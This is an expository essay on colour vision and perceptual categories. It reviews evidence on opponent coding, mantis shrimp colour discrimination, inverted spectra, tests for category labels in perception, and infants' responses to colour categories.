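Recordings from the brain can show which signals it combines. In the 1960s, Russell De Valois and colleagues recorded from the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex, and found cells that some wavelengths excite and others inhibit. These cells seemed to confirm Hering's theory.

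In 1984, Andrew Derrington, John Krauskopf and Peter Lennie measured the colour preferences of such cells in macaque monkeys more precisely. One group compared signals from long-wavelength and middle-wavelength cones. Another compared signals from short-wavelength cones with those from the other two types combined. To a person, the colours at opposite ends of the first comparison look roughly pinkish red and bluish green, and those of the second look closer to violet and yellowish green. The cells are opponent, but their axes do not match Hering's red–green and yellow–blue.

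In 2023, Bevil Conway and colleagues argued that researchers should give up Hering's theory. They rejected both its psychological claim, that Hering's three pairs are necessary and sufficient to describe any colour, and its physiological claim, that the brain has an innate mechanism for each pair. In their view, the comparisons that the retina makes between cones are an efficient way to encode useful information about light, and researchers shouldn't expect them to match unique hues.

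Another traditional argument for Hering's theory is that people who stare at a coloured patch and then look at a grey surface see an afterimage in the supposedly opposite colour. *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages* (2025) compared several models' predictions of afterimage colours, including those based on Hering's opposite colours, and rejected the opponent explanation.

Defenders of the theory can reply that a later stage in the cortex might recombine the signals along Hering's axes. They can also point out that unique hues are fairly stable. Vila-Tomás and colleagues cite studies in which people chose similar unique hues whether they viewed single wavelengths, colours on a screen or painted chips. *Cone Photoreceptor Sensitivities and Unique Hue Chromatic Responses* argues that these hues have a physiological basis, but Zaidi, Marshall and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Evolution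 of neural computations* that theories of colour based on unique hues had no physiological support.

The recordings are strong evidence against Hering's axes in the retina and the relay station. They don't rule out a cortical stage with those axes, but more hue judgements are unlikely to establish one, because a system that reads the three cone signals could produce the same judgements. Defenders of such a stage would need to find cells that respond along those axes.

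### Twelve receptors and poor discrimination

Biologists studied the mantis shrimp, a marine crustacean, in the opposite order, learning a great deal about its receptors before they knew how well it could tell colours apart. Some species have 12 types of colour receptor, which, as *Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans* notes, could in principle support a 12-dimensional colour space. But *A different form of color vision in Mantis Shrimp* (Thoen, How and colleagues, 2014) reports that, in tests, the animals were surprisingly poor at distinguishing wavelengths.

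Wang and Marshall (2025), in *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system*, give the smallest differences that various animals can detect, which depend on the part of the spectrum:

| Animal | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| Mantis shrimp | 15–25 nm |
| Honeybee | 5–20 nm |
| Goldfish | 3–20 nm |
| Human | 1–8 nm |

Thoen and colleagues concluded that mantis shrimps don't compare receptor signals in the usual opponent way. They proposed that the animals recognise colours as they scan a scene instead of making fine comparisons. In one version, called *binning*, the receptor with the strongest response determines the colour, so two wavelengths that most excite the same receptor would look alike. Nine of the receptor types cover the range from 400 to 700 nm. If they divided it evenly, each bin would be about 33 nm wide, and a light in the middle of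 a bin would be about 17 nm from the nearest boundary, which is close to the shrimps' measured limit for telling wavelengths apart.

Binning doesn't always lead to poor discrimination. Zaidi and colleagues used recordings from 279 cells in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, many of which respond only to a narrow range of colours. In a simulation with 45 colours, they could identify the colour fairly accurately by finding the most active cell, and more accurately by averaging the responses of cells with the same preference. Since this part of the cortex has millions of colour-tuned cells, its bins could be very narrow. The shrimps' poor performance fits a code with a few wide bins, but an animal with many narrow bins could use the same rule and discriminate well.

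Wang and Marshall tested whether mantis shrimps rely on binning alone. They trained the animals to choose a coloured target over two grey ones, then placed a filter over the tank so that most of the light was a single colour. In green light, a green target and a grey one both reflect mainly green. If the animals noticed only which receptor was most active, they should have confused the two.

Shrimps trained on green chose correctly 76 per cent of the time in green light, compared with 71 per cent in natural light. Those trained on red scored about 74 per cent in red light and 75 per cent in natural light. Guessing would have given 33 per cent. Accuracy among shrimps trained on blue fell from 76 to 40 per cent in blue light, which was not significantly better than guessing. Wang and Marshall calculated that the blue and grey targets produced very little contrast in that light.

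They concluded that mantis shrimps combine binning with opponent comparisons. The results are good evidence against pure binning, although they come from only eight animals each in the green and red groups and four in the blue group. Differences in brightness may also have influenced the animals' choices. In a follow-up experiment in dimmer red light, the animals did worse and tended to choose the darker grey target in two of the pairings.

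Thoen and colleagues were therefore too strong in concluding that poor discrimination ruled out opponent coding. An animal that fails to distinguish two wavelengths may have lost the information early, or may have it but not use it for that task. In National Geographic's *The mantis shrimp sees like a satellite* (2014), the biologist Thomas Cronin suggested that the shrimps might combine their signals differently for different tasks, making finer distinctions when judging mates than when recognising food.

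Even the receptors are more complicated than one would expect from the number 12. In *Spectral tuning and signaling of diverse and far red–sensitive rhodopsins*, Brouillon, Pushkarev and colleagues (2026) studied 17 light-sensitive proteins from one species, including three that absorb best at about 590 to 615 nm. They found that each row of receptors gets its sensitivity from several such proteins combined with coloured filters in the eye.

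### Could two people's colours be exchanged?

In 1690, the philosopher John Locke asked whether a violet could look to one person the way a marigold looks to another. Both would have learned to call violets "violet", so they might never discover the difference. Philosophers call this the *inverted spectrum*.

Suppose that Ben's colour experiences are Ann's with some exchanged. Ben can use the same colour names as Ann, but he also has to make the same similarity judgements. If Ann finds orange more like red than like blue, Ben must judge the same objects the same way. If the hues formed a perfectly even circle with no other differences between them, any rotation or reflection of the circle would meet this condition.

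The psychologist Stephen Palmer argued in 1999 that the asymmetries of real colour space limit which swaps of colour experience could go unnoticed. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue. If Ben saw lemons as Ann sees blueberries, and blueberries as she sees lemons, he should say that lemons are darker than blueberries. The swap would go unnoticed only if his experiences of light and dark were reversed too.

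Exchanging red and green causes less trouble with lightness, but there are other asymmetries. English has a basic name for light red, "pink", and for reddish yellow, "orange", but none for light green or greenish yellow. If people give pink and orange their own names because those colours look distinctive, then a person with red and green exchanged should find light green and greenish yellow objects distinctive instead. If the names are only a habit of English speakers, they provide no such evidence. (Research on colour categories in infants bears on this.)

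These arguments count against exchanges within the ordinary range of human colour experience. Palmer concluded more broadly that behaviour can reveal how a person's experiences are related to one another, but not what each one is like. Ben's experiences could be entirely different from Ann's but arranged in the same pattern, and he could still make all the same judgements. Philosophers who think that an experience of red is nothing more than its place in such a pattern would deny that Ben's experiences differed from Ann's.

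Palmer's asymmetries also reveal the exchange only if Ann and Ben form judgements from their experiences in the same way. Otherwise, as in Anderson's proof, a different process could hide it. If Ben experienced lemons as dark but had a process that reversed his judgements of lightness, he would still say that lemons were lighter than blueberries. His answers would not rule this out, though it seems far-fetched for a human being.

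The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin pointed out in 1996 that genetics might produce people who see red and green exchanged. Some colour-blind people have the middle-wavelength pigment in the cones that would normally contain the long-wavelength one, and others have the reverse. A person who inherited both changes would have the two pigments exchanged. If the brain treated each cone as though it contained its usual pigment, that person might see red things as others see green ones. But the brain might instead learn from the signals which cones contain which pigment, and then nothing would look unusual. Colour matching can't distinguish these possibilities, because exchanging two rows of L is reversible and so leaves every match unchanged.

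## Does sensitivity to a category show that the category is represented?

Colour matching measures how finely people can tell lights apart, but people also sort colours into categories. A rainbow seems to contain separate stripes, although the wavelength of its light changes smoothly across it. Similarly, people often tell a "be" from a "de" more easily than they tell apart two versions of "be" that differ physically by the same amount. Westfall and Green argue that most of this evidence supports a weaker conclusion than that perception represents the categories themselves.

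On a traditional view, perception is always specific and abstraction comes later. Nothing looks red without looking some particular shade of red. Locke thought that people abstract the idea of red from their experiences of red things. In 1981, Dretske described perception and abstraction as using different codes. On his account, the senses deliver each piece of information mixed with a lot of other information, and a later stage extracts the piece it needs.

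A representation *extracts* a property if it, or a separable part of it, stands for that property and for nothing else or nothing more specific. A part is separable if it can stay the same while other parts change or disappear. In a sentence about a red house, for example, "red" is separable because it stays the same when "barn" replaces "house". Westfall and Green call a representation that extracts an abstract property a *category label*. Explicit abstraction produces such a label, while implicit abstraction only arranges specific representations so that a later process can easily work out the category.

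### Sensitivity without a label

Implicit abstraction can affect the content of perception. Shape distinguishes saloon cars from SUVs better than colour does, so someone who often tells them apart may come to see the differences in shape as larger than they are. Perception can also pull things towards typical members of their category. Suppose a device for sorting the 64 hues treats hue 16 as typical of red and hue 48 as typical of everything else. It stores each hue as the value halfway between that hue and the nearer typical one. Hues 24 and 28 become 20 and 22, while hues 30 and 34 become 23 and 41. Both pairs were four steps apart, but the pair that straddles the boundary is now much easier to tell apart, even though the device has stored only specific hues.

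If a perceptual system's measurements are noisy, and it treats hues near 16 and 48 as more likely than others, its best estimate of any hue will lean towards them, even if it never determines which typical hue is nearer.

Van Geert and Wagemans found a similar pattern with shapes in 2023. They made a series of outlines that changed in equal steps from a car to a turtle, then asked people whether two outlines were the same or how similar they looked. People found pairs near the middle of the series easiest to tell apart, as they would if perception labelled each outline "car" or "turtle". But they also found two car-like outlines easier to tell apart when both were further from the typical car. A label alone doesn't explain that, because both outlines would have the same one, whereas a pull towards typical shapes explains both results.

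Concrete outputs, such as detailed reproductions, can also show the influence of a category. In a 2021 experiment by Dubova and Goldstone, people learned to sort pictures of fish that varied in two features, only one of which mattered for the sorting. They then reproduced a fish by adjusting another picture. They were more precise about the feature that mattered, and their errors tended towards the middle of the fish's category.

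Implicit abstraction can also lie in the vehicles, without changing how things look. Westfall and Green imagine a system that stores each shade as a string of six binary digits. Every string for a shade of red, such as 110011 or 101101, reads the same backwards, while every string for a shade of purple, such as 101010, repeats a pair of digits. A later process could identify reds by checking whether the string is symmetrical. But no digit means "red", and the symmetry is a property of the same string that specifies the shade.

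The neuroscientists James DiCarlo and David Cox proposed in 2007 that the visual system does something comparable, which they call *untangling*. The activity of a group of neurons at any moment can be written as a list of numbers, which defines a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. The point moves as a dog turns around or moves away, and the points for all views of the dog form a curved surface. In early visual areas, the surfaces for different objects are so tangled that no flat boundary separates them. Later areas rearrange the activity until a flat boundary can separate the surfaces.

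In a simplified example, an early area has two neurons and a later area has three. Two of the later neurons copy the early ones, and the third is active only when both of the others are.

| View | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 2 × neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog facing left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog facing right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat facing left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat facing right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

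With only the first two neurons, no straight line can separate dogs from cats. The point halfway between the two dogs is also halfway between the two cats, so it would have to lie on both sides of the line. With the third neuron, the weighted sum in the last column separates them. The later area has no new information about the animal, because the first two neurons determine the third neuron's activity. It also has no neuron that means "dog". The third neuron is active for one view of the dog and silent for the other. A label appears only if some further process calculates the sum and compares it with, say, 0.5.

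Recordings from macaque monkeys fit this account. In 2005, Hung and colleagues found that a weighted sum of activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area, was enough to identify an object's category. (Researchers who study neural networks use similar readouts, called probes.) The category information is also in the primary visual cortex, but it is much harder to read out there. This difference is good evidence of untangling, but it doesn't show whether the monkey's visual system calculates the sum itself or leaves that to later stages.

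Whether implicit abstraction counts as representing a category depends partly on how one uses the word "represent". Westfall and Green doubt that it counts. They compare it with the way people see shaded patches as bumps or hollows, which makes sense only if light comes from above. The visual system may simply work in a way that suits a world lit from above, without any internal state that means "light comes from above". They don't object to calling such sensitivity "implicit representation", as long as nobody confuses it with having a label for the category.

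### Does an analog code represent every category?

The philosopher John Kulvicki holds that analog representations automatically represent less specific properties along with specific ones. When a mercury thermometer reads 75 degrees Fahrenheit, its mercury also ends somewhere between the marks for 70 and 80. That less specific property carries only the information that the temperature is between 70 and 80. The word "square" has no comparable feature that means just "rectangle". On this view, if the brain encodes shades of colour in an analog way, seeing burgundy is enough to represent red.

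Westfall and Green reply that the mercury also ends between 61 and 93, and between 2 and 76, so by the same reasoning the thermometer represents those ranges and countless others. Similarly, an analog code for colour would represent burgundy both as red and as belonging to an arbitrary category made up of half the reds and half the purples. People notice differences across the boundary between red and purple more readily than equally large differences within either colour, but nobody has found a similar effect for the arbitrary category. Kulvicki's account can't explain this contrast because it treats the two categories alike.

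Kulvicki could answer that an analog state has all these abstract contents but that later processes use only a few. This is consistent, but the later processes would then explain the sensitivity to red, and calling the analog state a representation of red would add nothing. The thermometer also does not meet the definition of extraction, because the same height that shows the temperature is in the seventies also shows that it is 75, and nobody can remove the specific information and keep the general.

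### The Dissimilarity Test

If stretching and pulling can make members of a category look alike, evidence for a label has to come from cases where they look different. Westfall and Green propose a *Dissimilarity Test*:

1. Choose two items, A and B, from one category and a third, C, from another. For example, A is a red that is almost purple, B is a red that is almost orange, and C is a purple that is almost red.
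2. Check that A looks more like C than like B, even after any stretching or pulling has had its effect.
3. Find a perceptual process that treats A and B alike and C differently.

When A looks more like C but belongs to the same category as B, a process that relied only on appearance would group A with C. A system that groups A with B must therefore be responding to the category.

The third step has to involve a perceptual process because spoken answers would make the test too easy. People call A and B "red" and C "purple", but this shows only that they have a label by the time they speak. The threshold device stores only hue numbers, yet it answers in the same pattern. It prints "red" for hues 0 and 31 and "not red" for hue 32, although 31 is much closer to 32 than to 0. Passing the test therefore shows that a system has worked out the category by the time it responds, not that it stored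 the category earlier.

Westfall and Green regard a pass as strong evidence for a label and a failure as only weak evidence against one. A system might have a label for red that the process under test happens to ignore. Motion perception, for instance, might match objects by brightness even if another part of the visual system has labelled their colours. Westfall and Green know of no persuasive evidence that colour perception passes. (Studies of infants' responses to colour categories don't settle it either, because a pull towards typical shades could explain them.)

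### Discs, rings and words

Perception of shape provides better evidence. A solid disc, a solid square and a thick letter S belong to the same *topological* category because you can stretch and bend any one of them into the others without tearing or gluing. A ring belongs to a different category because it has a hole. Yet a disc looks more like a ring than like an S. The disc also differs from the S at least as much as it differs from the ring in area, fineness of detail and total light.

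In 1985, the psychologist Lin Chen showed people a figure in the centre of a screen for 150 milliseconds. After a gap of 20 to 30 milliseconds, two new figures appeared, one on each side. In such displays, the first figure seems to jump to one side and turn into the figure there. More than 80 per cent of the time, people saw it turn into the figure with the same number of holes. They saw a disc become a solid square rather than a ring, and a hollow square become a ring rather than a solid square.

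Zhou and colleagues found in 2010 that the same categories matter when people keep track of objects. People followed four moving shapes among four others while the shapes kept changing. Changes from a disc to a square, an S or a dumbbell did not significantly affect their accuracy, but changes from a disc to a ring reduced it. In a 2020 study, Xi and colleagues used *crowding*, the difficulty of recognising something at the edge of vision when other things closely surround it. Crowding is worse when the neighbours seem to belong with the target. People found it easier to judge which way an S was facing when its neighbours were hollow than when they were solid.

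Visual processing of words may also pass this test. The lower-case word "beach" looks more like "6each" than like "BEACH", but only "BEACH" is the same word. In 2004, Dehaene and colleagues found that briefly showing people "RAGE" reduced a brain area's response to "rage" straight afterwards, as if the area had just processed the same thing. In 2013, Hanif and colleagues had people stare at a word such as "cover" for five seconds, then look at a blend of "cover" and "voice". People tended to see the blend as "voice", even when it was in capitals and the first word was not. Westfall and Green consider these findings weaker evidence than the results on holes, because they don't show how far other visual processes use a word's identity.

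Overall similarity does not easily explain the results on holes. Even if motion perception has its own measure of similarity that gives holes extra weight, the visual system needs some state that registers holes separately from the rest of the shape to apply that weight. Such a state is close to what Westfall and Green mean by a label.

It is less certain that several processes share one label. Motion perception, tracking and crowding might each detect holes independently, just as the threshold device computes the category only when it prints. Westfall and Green think it unrealistic that the information is only implicit in representations of exact shape. They cite a 1969 proof by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert that no set of local checks, each limited to a fixed number of points, can determine topological properties.

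That argument is too strong for these shapes, because Minsky and Papert also identified an exception. Local counts can determine a figure's number of separate pieces minus its number of holes. On a grid, this equals the number of filled squares, minus the number of filled pairs that share a side, plus the number of completely filled two-by-two blocks. A solid three-by-three square gives 9 − 12 + 4 = 1. Emptying its central square gives 8 − 8 + 0 = 0. Any figure in one piece without holes gives 1, including a thin S, so a weighted sum of local counts can distinguish discs from rings. This sum takes little enough computation that each process could calculate it separately.

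It would be more efficient to calculate once whether a shape has a hole and use the result for both motion and tracking, but Sternberg's experiment on searching a list suggests that the mind isn't always efficient. Experimenters could test for a shared label by having people stare at rings for a long time. If this weakened the effect of holes on perceived motion and on tracking by the same amount, a shared label would be more likely.

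### From a label to a language-like code

A label that passes the Dissimilarity Test could have almost any format. A single neuron whose firing rate rose with the number of holes in a figure would register nothing more specific about the figure, so it would be a label in an analog code. A single bit could also serve as a label without belonging to a language-like code, as in the one-bit device.

Westfall and Green argue that labels are at least well suited to thought. Nothing obvious prevents a separate label from combining with many other representations, including "not" and "or", whereas it is unclear how a whole stretched similarity space could combine with anything. They therefore favour the view that explicit abstraction uses concepts, the same representations people use in reasoning. But this shows only that the labels could take part in a language-like code.

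In 2003, Chen and colleagues rewarded honeybees for visiting a ring rather than an S. The bees then preferred a hollow diamond to a cross without further training. Westfall and Green consider two replies to the objection that bees have no concepts. Bees may have simple concepts, or the same kind of label may be a concept in humans, who can reason with it, but not in bees. If the second reply is right, finding a label in an experiment doesn't by itself show that a system has a language-like code, because that depends on what the rest of the system can do with the label.

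Quilty-Dunn offers evidence that the visual system combines labels with representations of particular objects, which psychologists call *object files*. In a typical experiment, a word or picture appears briefly in each of two identical boxes. The empty boxes then move to new positions, and an item appears in one of them. People respond faster if it matches either of the earlier items, and faster still if it matches the one that was in the same box. Since the boxes look alike and have moved, the extra speed must come from a record of what was in each one.

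Gordon and Irwin found in 1996 that this *preview benefit* survives a change from "bread" to "BREAD". Quilty-Dunn argues that an image-like record would combine the identity of the word with its lower-case shape, so the benefit shouldn't carry over to different shapes. In a later experiment, the benefit also carried over from the word "apple" to a picture of an apple, although the two have no shape in common. Jordan and colleagues found in 2010 that it also carried over from pictures to sounds. People matched a ringing sound to a picture of a telephone more quickly if the sound came from the side to which the telephone's box had moved.

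Associations between images don't easily explain these results. Reading "doctor" makes people faster to recognise "nurse", but Gordon and Irwin found no extra benefit when "nurse" appeared in the same box as "doctor". People seem to have linked the box to the identity of the word, not to everything the word brings to mind. Quilty-Dunn concludes that object files contain discursive symbols, though he thinks perception also produces image-like representations.

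### Block's defence of iconic perception

Block holds that all perception is iconic and that the preview benefit comes from *working memory*, the limited store that people use to keep information in mind for a task. In the experiments with words and sounds, people saw only empty boxes for a second or more, and in another study the benefit lasted through eight seconds of empty boxes. Block thinks that working memory converts what people saw into concepts, so an abstract record may reflect that conversion rather than the original perception.

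Working memory can discard visual detail. In 2022, Kwak and Curtis scanned people who were remembering either the tilt of a striped pattern or the direction of a cloud of moving dots. A decoder trained on one task also worked on the other. The displays were very different, but the tasks required similar answers, and both memories looked like a single tilted stripe when the researchers converted the brain activity into an image.

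Quilty-Dunn replies that object files behave like products of perception even when working memory holds them. Mitroff and colleagues showed people two objects that met and could have either passed through each other or bounced apart. People nearly always said that the objects had passed through each other, but the preview benefit followed the paths of objects that bounced. If people's considered judgements controlled object files, the benefit should have followed the paths they reported. The result is good evidence that perception determines which object keeps which file. It doesn't show when a label such as "bread" enters the file, so Block can still say that this happens in working memory.

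Block also has evidence that object perception is iconic. When a tilted bar disappears and a bar with a different tilt appears nearby, people can see one bar moving and rotating through the angles in between. They see the rotation only if the bars look like separate objects, not like visible parts of a larger shape. Block takes the smooth change as evidence of an analog code.

*The Perception–Cognition Border* (Green, 2023) argues that any code would produce this result. Real objects don't jump from one angle to another, so a visual system that works out the most likely path will represent the angles in between, even if it records each angle as an arbitrary symbol. Green contrasts this with mental rotation, where people only have to say whether two shapes match, which doesn't require them to represent the intermediate angles. This reply is convincing because a smooth change in what people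 see concerns content, and a digital code can also represent smooth changes.

Block's other evidence comes from attention. After a cue at one end of a rectangle, people respond faster to a target at the other end than to one equally far away in another rectangle. This advantage shrinks with distance from the cue and when one side of the rectangle is missing. Block argues that these gradual effects would be surprising if objects and space were represented in different formats. But in a 2013 experiment by Shomstein and Johnson, the advantage reversed when people earned more for finding targets in the other rectangle. Green points out that knowledge about rewards was also guiding attention through space, and that nobody would conclude that this knowledge is picture-like.

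Even if parts of an object file are iconic, other parts may not be. Green proposes that each file has a marker, like the word "this", which refers to an object without describing it, and a separate store for the object's features. The store could hold some features in an analog code. The marker explains how people keep track of an object that changes colour and shape. Block thinks an iconic representation could do this without a marker, as long as the object holds together and moves along a continuous path. Green answers that people can track a cluster of fragments as well as a solid shape, and that a sudden change of colour can remove the preview benefit even when the object stays whole and keeps moving smoothly. This counts against Block's rule for linking successive images, but a more flexible rule might still work without a marker.

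Part of the disagreement is about the word "iconic". Quilty-Dunn expects each part of an icon to encode several properties at once, so people should usually remember or forget those properties together. Fougnie and Alvarez (2011) found that people often remembered a triangle's colour but not its tilt, or the reverse. Quilty-Dunn takes this as evidence of separate symbols. Block points out that in the same study, people rarely remembered a rectangle's height without its width. He concludes that whether two properties stay together depends on the properties, not on whether the representation is iconic. Block also counts analog codes as iconic, so separate analog codes for colour and tilt would both be iconic in his sense. The memory results therefore support separate representations of colour and tilt, but not a discursive format for either.

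The preview experiments go further than the Dissimilarity Test because they show that people can attach the same label to different objects. "Bread" can go with either box, much as a predicate can apply to different subjects. This is good evidence that people bind labels to objects, whether in perception or in working memory. But Smolensky's method can bind "bread" to one box and "apple" to the other without any unit that stands for bread alone. The preview benefit would be the same if a later process recovered the right word for each box.

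These experiments provide evidence for at most three of the six properties that Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum associate with a language-like code: discrete constituents, predicates that apply to arguments, and abstract content. They provide no evidence that vision has symbols for "not" or "or", which Block thinks perception lacks.

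## Do infants who respond to colour categories represent those categories?

Infants a few months old know no colour words, yet they react more strongly to a change from green to blue than to a seemingly equal change between two greens. Block cites such reactions to argue that perception can represent a category without using a concept, the kind of representation people reason with.

Infants between roughly 6 and 11 months old respond to colours by category, which he takes as a sign that their perception represents the categories. But they don't normally use colour when they form expectations about objects, so he concludes that they aren't using colour concepts. He dates perceptual colour categories to 4 to 6 months, the beginning of colour concepts to 11 or 12 months, and colour words to about 3 years. If he is right, a system can have a label for "blue" that it can't reason with.

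### How infants respond to a change of colour

Infants gradually lose interest in something they see repeatedly and look longer at something that seems new. Skelton and colleagues used this in 2017 to test for colour categories in infants aged 4 to 6 months. Each infant saw one hue on eight trials and then a new hue. According to *Infants look longer at colours that adults like*, which reanalysed the data, separate groups of infants saw 13 pairs of hues. The infants clearly preferred the new hue in some pairs but had little or no preference in others, although infants can often tell such hues apart when they see them together. The results divided the hues into five groups, roughly red, yellow, green, blue and purple.

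Block notes that four of the five boundaries between the groups match common boundaries in the world's languages, and that comparisons between cones might explain four of the groups. Categories that people learn later may affect perception less. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* reports no extra sensitivity to colour differences around the boundary between purple and pink, and suggests that this may be linked to the absence of pink from the infants' categories.

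Looking times depend on memory, because an infant has to compare the new hue with one from earlier trials. Green (2024), in *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts*, objects that the categories might therefore arise in working memory, which Block regards as a mixture of perception and thought. Skelton and colleagues described their results as evidence about "recognition memory". Block could reply, as he says in his book, that a preference for novelty doesn't require working memory because two briefer kinds of visual memory are enough. But one of these lasts a few hundred milliseconds at most, and by his own account a new stimulus easily destroys the other, so probably neither could last from one trial to the next.

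Another experiment avoids the problem by showing both colours at once. In 2005, Franklin and colleagues showed 4-month-olds a coloured patch on a background of a different colour but the same brightness. The infants moved their eyes to the patch faster when one colour was blue and the other green than when both belonged to the same category. The two pairs of colours were equally far apart in a standard colour space, where equal distances are supposed to represent equal visible differences. Adults showed the same effect.

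Brain measurements also suggest that the effect starts in vision. Kuriki, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Cortical Representation of Color Categories in Prelingual Infants*, used light to measure changes in blood oxygen in infants aged 5 to 7 months. The infants watched a display alternate between green and blue, or between two greens. Alternating between green and blue produced a larger response towards the sides of the back of the head, but not at the very back, where visual processing in the cortex begins.

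### A pull towards two typical shades

Block explains the effect on eye movements by saying that infants represent two greens as both being green, so a green and a blue look less alike to them than two greens do. Green replies that a bias towards typical shades, similar to one that can distort adults' perception of shapes, would have the same effect even if infants didn't mentally label colours as green or blue.

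The explanation depends on how a visual system should deal with noisy measurements. Feldman and colleagues worked out the mathematics for speech sounds in 2009, and it applies equally well to hues. Suppose that hues lie along a line, with a typical green at 0 and a typical blue at 10. The system's *prior*, the probability it assigns to each hue before measuring anything, has two equal bell-shaped peaks at these values, each with a variance of 4. The measurement noise is also bell-shaped, with a variance of 4.

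If there were only one peak, the best estimate would be halfway between the peak and the measurement, because the two variances are equal. With two peaks, the system can average the two halfway points, giving each a weight equal to the probability that the hue belongs to that peak. For a measurement of 4, the halfway points are 2 and 7, and the probabilities are 78 and 22 per cent. The estimate is

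0.78 × 2 + 0.22 × 7 ≈ 3.1

| Measured hue | Probability that it belongs to the peak at 0 | Perceived hue | Distance from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 0.0 | – |
| 2 | 98% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 78% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 22% | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Each measured hue is 2 away from the next. Close to the typical green, a step of 2 shrinks to 1.1. The next step, still within green, stays at about 2.0, and the step across the boundary grows to 3.8. Against a background at 4, a patch at 6 would therefore stand out more than a patch at 2, and an infant's eyes might move to it sooner.

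The stretching magnifies the noise in the measurements as well as the difference between the hues, so it adds no information and can't by itself help an infant distinguish two colours that those measurements confuse. But the patches in the eye-movement experiment were easy to see, so the explanation requires only that infants look sooner at a patch that seems more different from its background.

This calculation arguably uses categories, since "78 per cent likely to belong to the peak at 0" is close to a label that means "probably green". But the system can get the same estimate without that step if it stores the prior as a single curve with two humps and averages over all possible hues, weighting each by the height of the curve and by how well it fits the measurement. Nothing in this second calculation stands for green as a whole. The two methods give the same estimate for every measurement,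 so a person's or an infant's colour judgements could not show which one the brain uses.

Experiments with adults face the same difficulty. In 2015, Bae and colleagues showed people a coloured square and asked them to click on its shade on a colour wheel. Their choices leaned towards shades that other people had rated as the best examples of colour words. The bias appeared even when the square and the wheel were both in view, and it was stronger when the square disappeared first. Bae and colleagues fitted the results with a model that combines an explicit category with a noisy estimate of the exact shade. They acknowledged that their current analyses could not exclude the possibility that a prior with peaks at the typical shades would fit the results as well.

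Westfall and Green report that Block claimed in 2024 that working memory is biased towards the centres of categories but perception is not. If so, a bias towards typical shades could not explain the eye movements, which don't depend on working memory. They reply that, in the same experiment, Bae and colleagues found the bias while people could still see the square, so perception was probably already biased, and memory only increased the bias.

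This is a good reply about adults, but adults have colour words. Block describes a later eye-movement study in which infants showed the category effect only for patches on their left, which the right half of the brain processes. In adults the effect was slightly larger for patches on the right, which are processed by the left half, where language is usually handled. Scientific American's *Do Infants See Colors Differently?* calls the adult effect language-driven, though Block notes that studies of the two halves of the adult brain have given inconsistent results. If words contribute to the adult effect, the adult bias towards typical shades is weak evidence that infants have the same bias.

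Green argues, correctly, that the infant results don't establish category labels, but doesn't claim to refute them. The labels and the peaks in the prior are both assumptions, and either would make infants look sooner at a patch from another category.

### When a red ball comes out green

The rest of Block's argument depends on what infants do when an object goes out of sight. In 1999, Teresa Wilcox showed infants an object that passed behind a screen too narrow to hide two objects. Sometimes a different object came out on the other side, as if the first had changed. Infants aged 4.5 months looked longer when a box went behind the screen and a ball came out. But infants had to be 11.5 months old before they looked longer when a red ball went behind it and a green ball came out.

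In 2000, Tremoulet and colleagues showed 12-month-olds two objects, such as a disc and a triangle, that came out from behind a screen one after the other and went back. The experimenters then removed the screen to reveal either those two objects or two identical ones. If the original objects had different shapes, the infants looked longer at the identical pair. If the objects had differed only in colour, they didn't. Block points out that the infants had to remember the first object for about four seconds while they watched the second, which requires working memory.

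Block uses an experiment from Jean-Rémy Hochmann's 2010 doctoral thesis to answer the suggestion that infants might see colour as something that changes easily and so tells them little about which object they are looking at. In the experiment, 12-month-olds saw pairs of figures on a screen. For some infants, a pair with the same shape meant that a toy was about to appear on one side, and they learned to look there. When the signal was a shared colour, infants showed no significant sign of learning. The colours needed to match only at that moment, so it shouldn't have mattered whether infants thought of colour as permanent. But Block says that a failure to find an effect is hard to interpret, because a different method might have found one.

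Infants can use colour under some conditions. In 2004, Wilcox and Catherine Chapa showed 7.5-month-olds a red container that someone used to pour salt and a green one that someone used to pound a peg. After this training, the infants looked longer when a red ball went behind a narrow screen and a green one came out. Block argues that training can lead infants to notice colour without showing that they noticed it before. Green thinks it more likely that they already had colour concepts and learned from the demonstration that colour mattered, since acquiring a new concept from a few demonstrations would be a much bigger step. But according to Block, infants under 9.5 months who trained with red and green tended not to do better with other pairs of colours, so they don't seem to have learned that colour matters in general.

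Block needs to show only that infants perceive colour categories without using colour concepts, not that they lack those concepts. Green suggests two ways infants might use the concepts and still not look longer. They might use them when seeing the ball but not when predicting what will come out. Or they might notice the change but not find it surprising, because a thing's apparent colour often changes as it moves from light into shadow.

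The best evidence for Green's side comes from Kaldy and Blaser's 2009 study of 9-month-olds. To find a change of shape and a change of colour that attracted infants' attention equally, they showed a plain object beside a more complex one, or a yellow object beside a redder one, and recorded which the infants looked at first. They then showed another group one object from a pair, hid it behind a screen for two seconds, and revealed either the same object or the other one. The infants looked longer after both kinds of change, but their reaction to a new colour lasted for three trials, while their reaction to a new shape faded after one. These infants had no training linking colour to a function.

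In 2010, Woods and Wilcox found that 7.5-month-olds reacted at the narrow screen when colour and brightness changed together, but not when only one of them changed. Block had considered whether infants find colour less noticeable than shape, and said that this might explain why they lack colour concepts. Kaldy and Blaser's results make that explanation hard to maintain, because infants used colour just as readily once the changes were equally noticeable.

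However, the results don't show that infants used a concept such as "yellow". An infant who remembered the exact shade of the hidden object, and had no representation of yellow in general, would also look longer when a redder object appeared. Green assumes for the sake of argument that infants' expectations about objects involve concepts, since otherwise none of these experiments would bear on the dispute. Even on that assumption, the concept could be of a particular shade. Kaldy and Blaser's experiment is good evidence that untrained infants don't ignore colour, but much weaker evidence that they think about colour categories.

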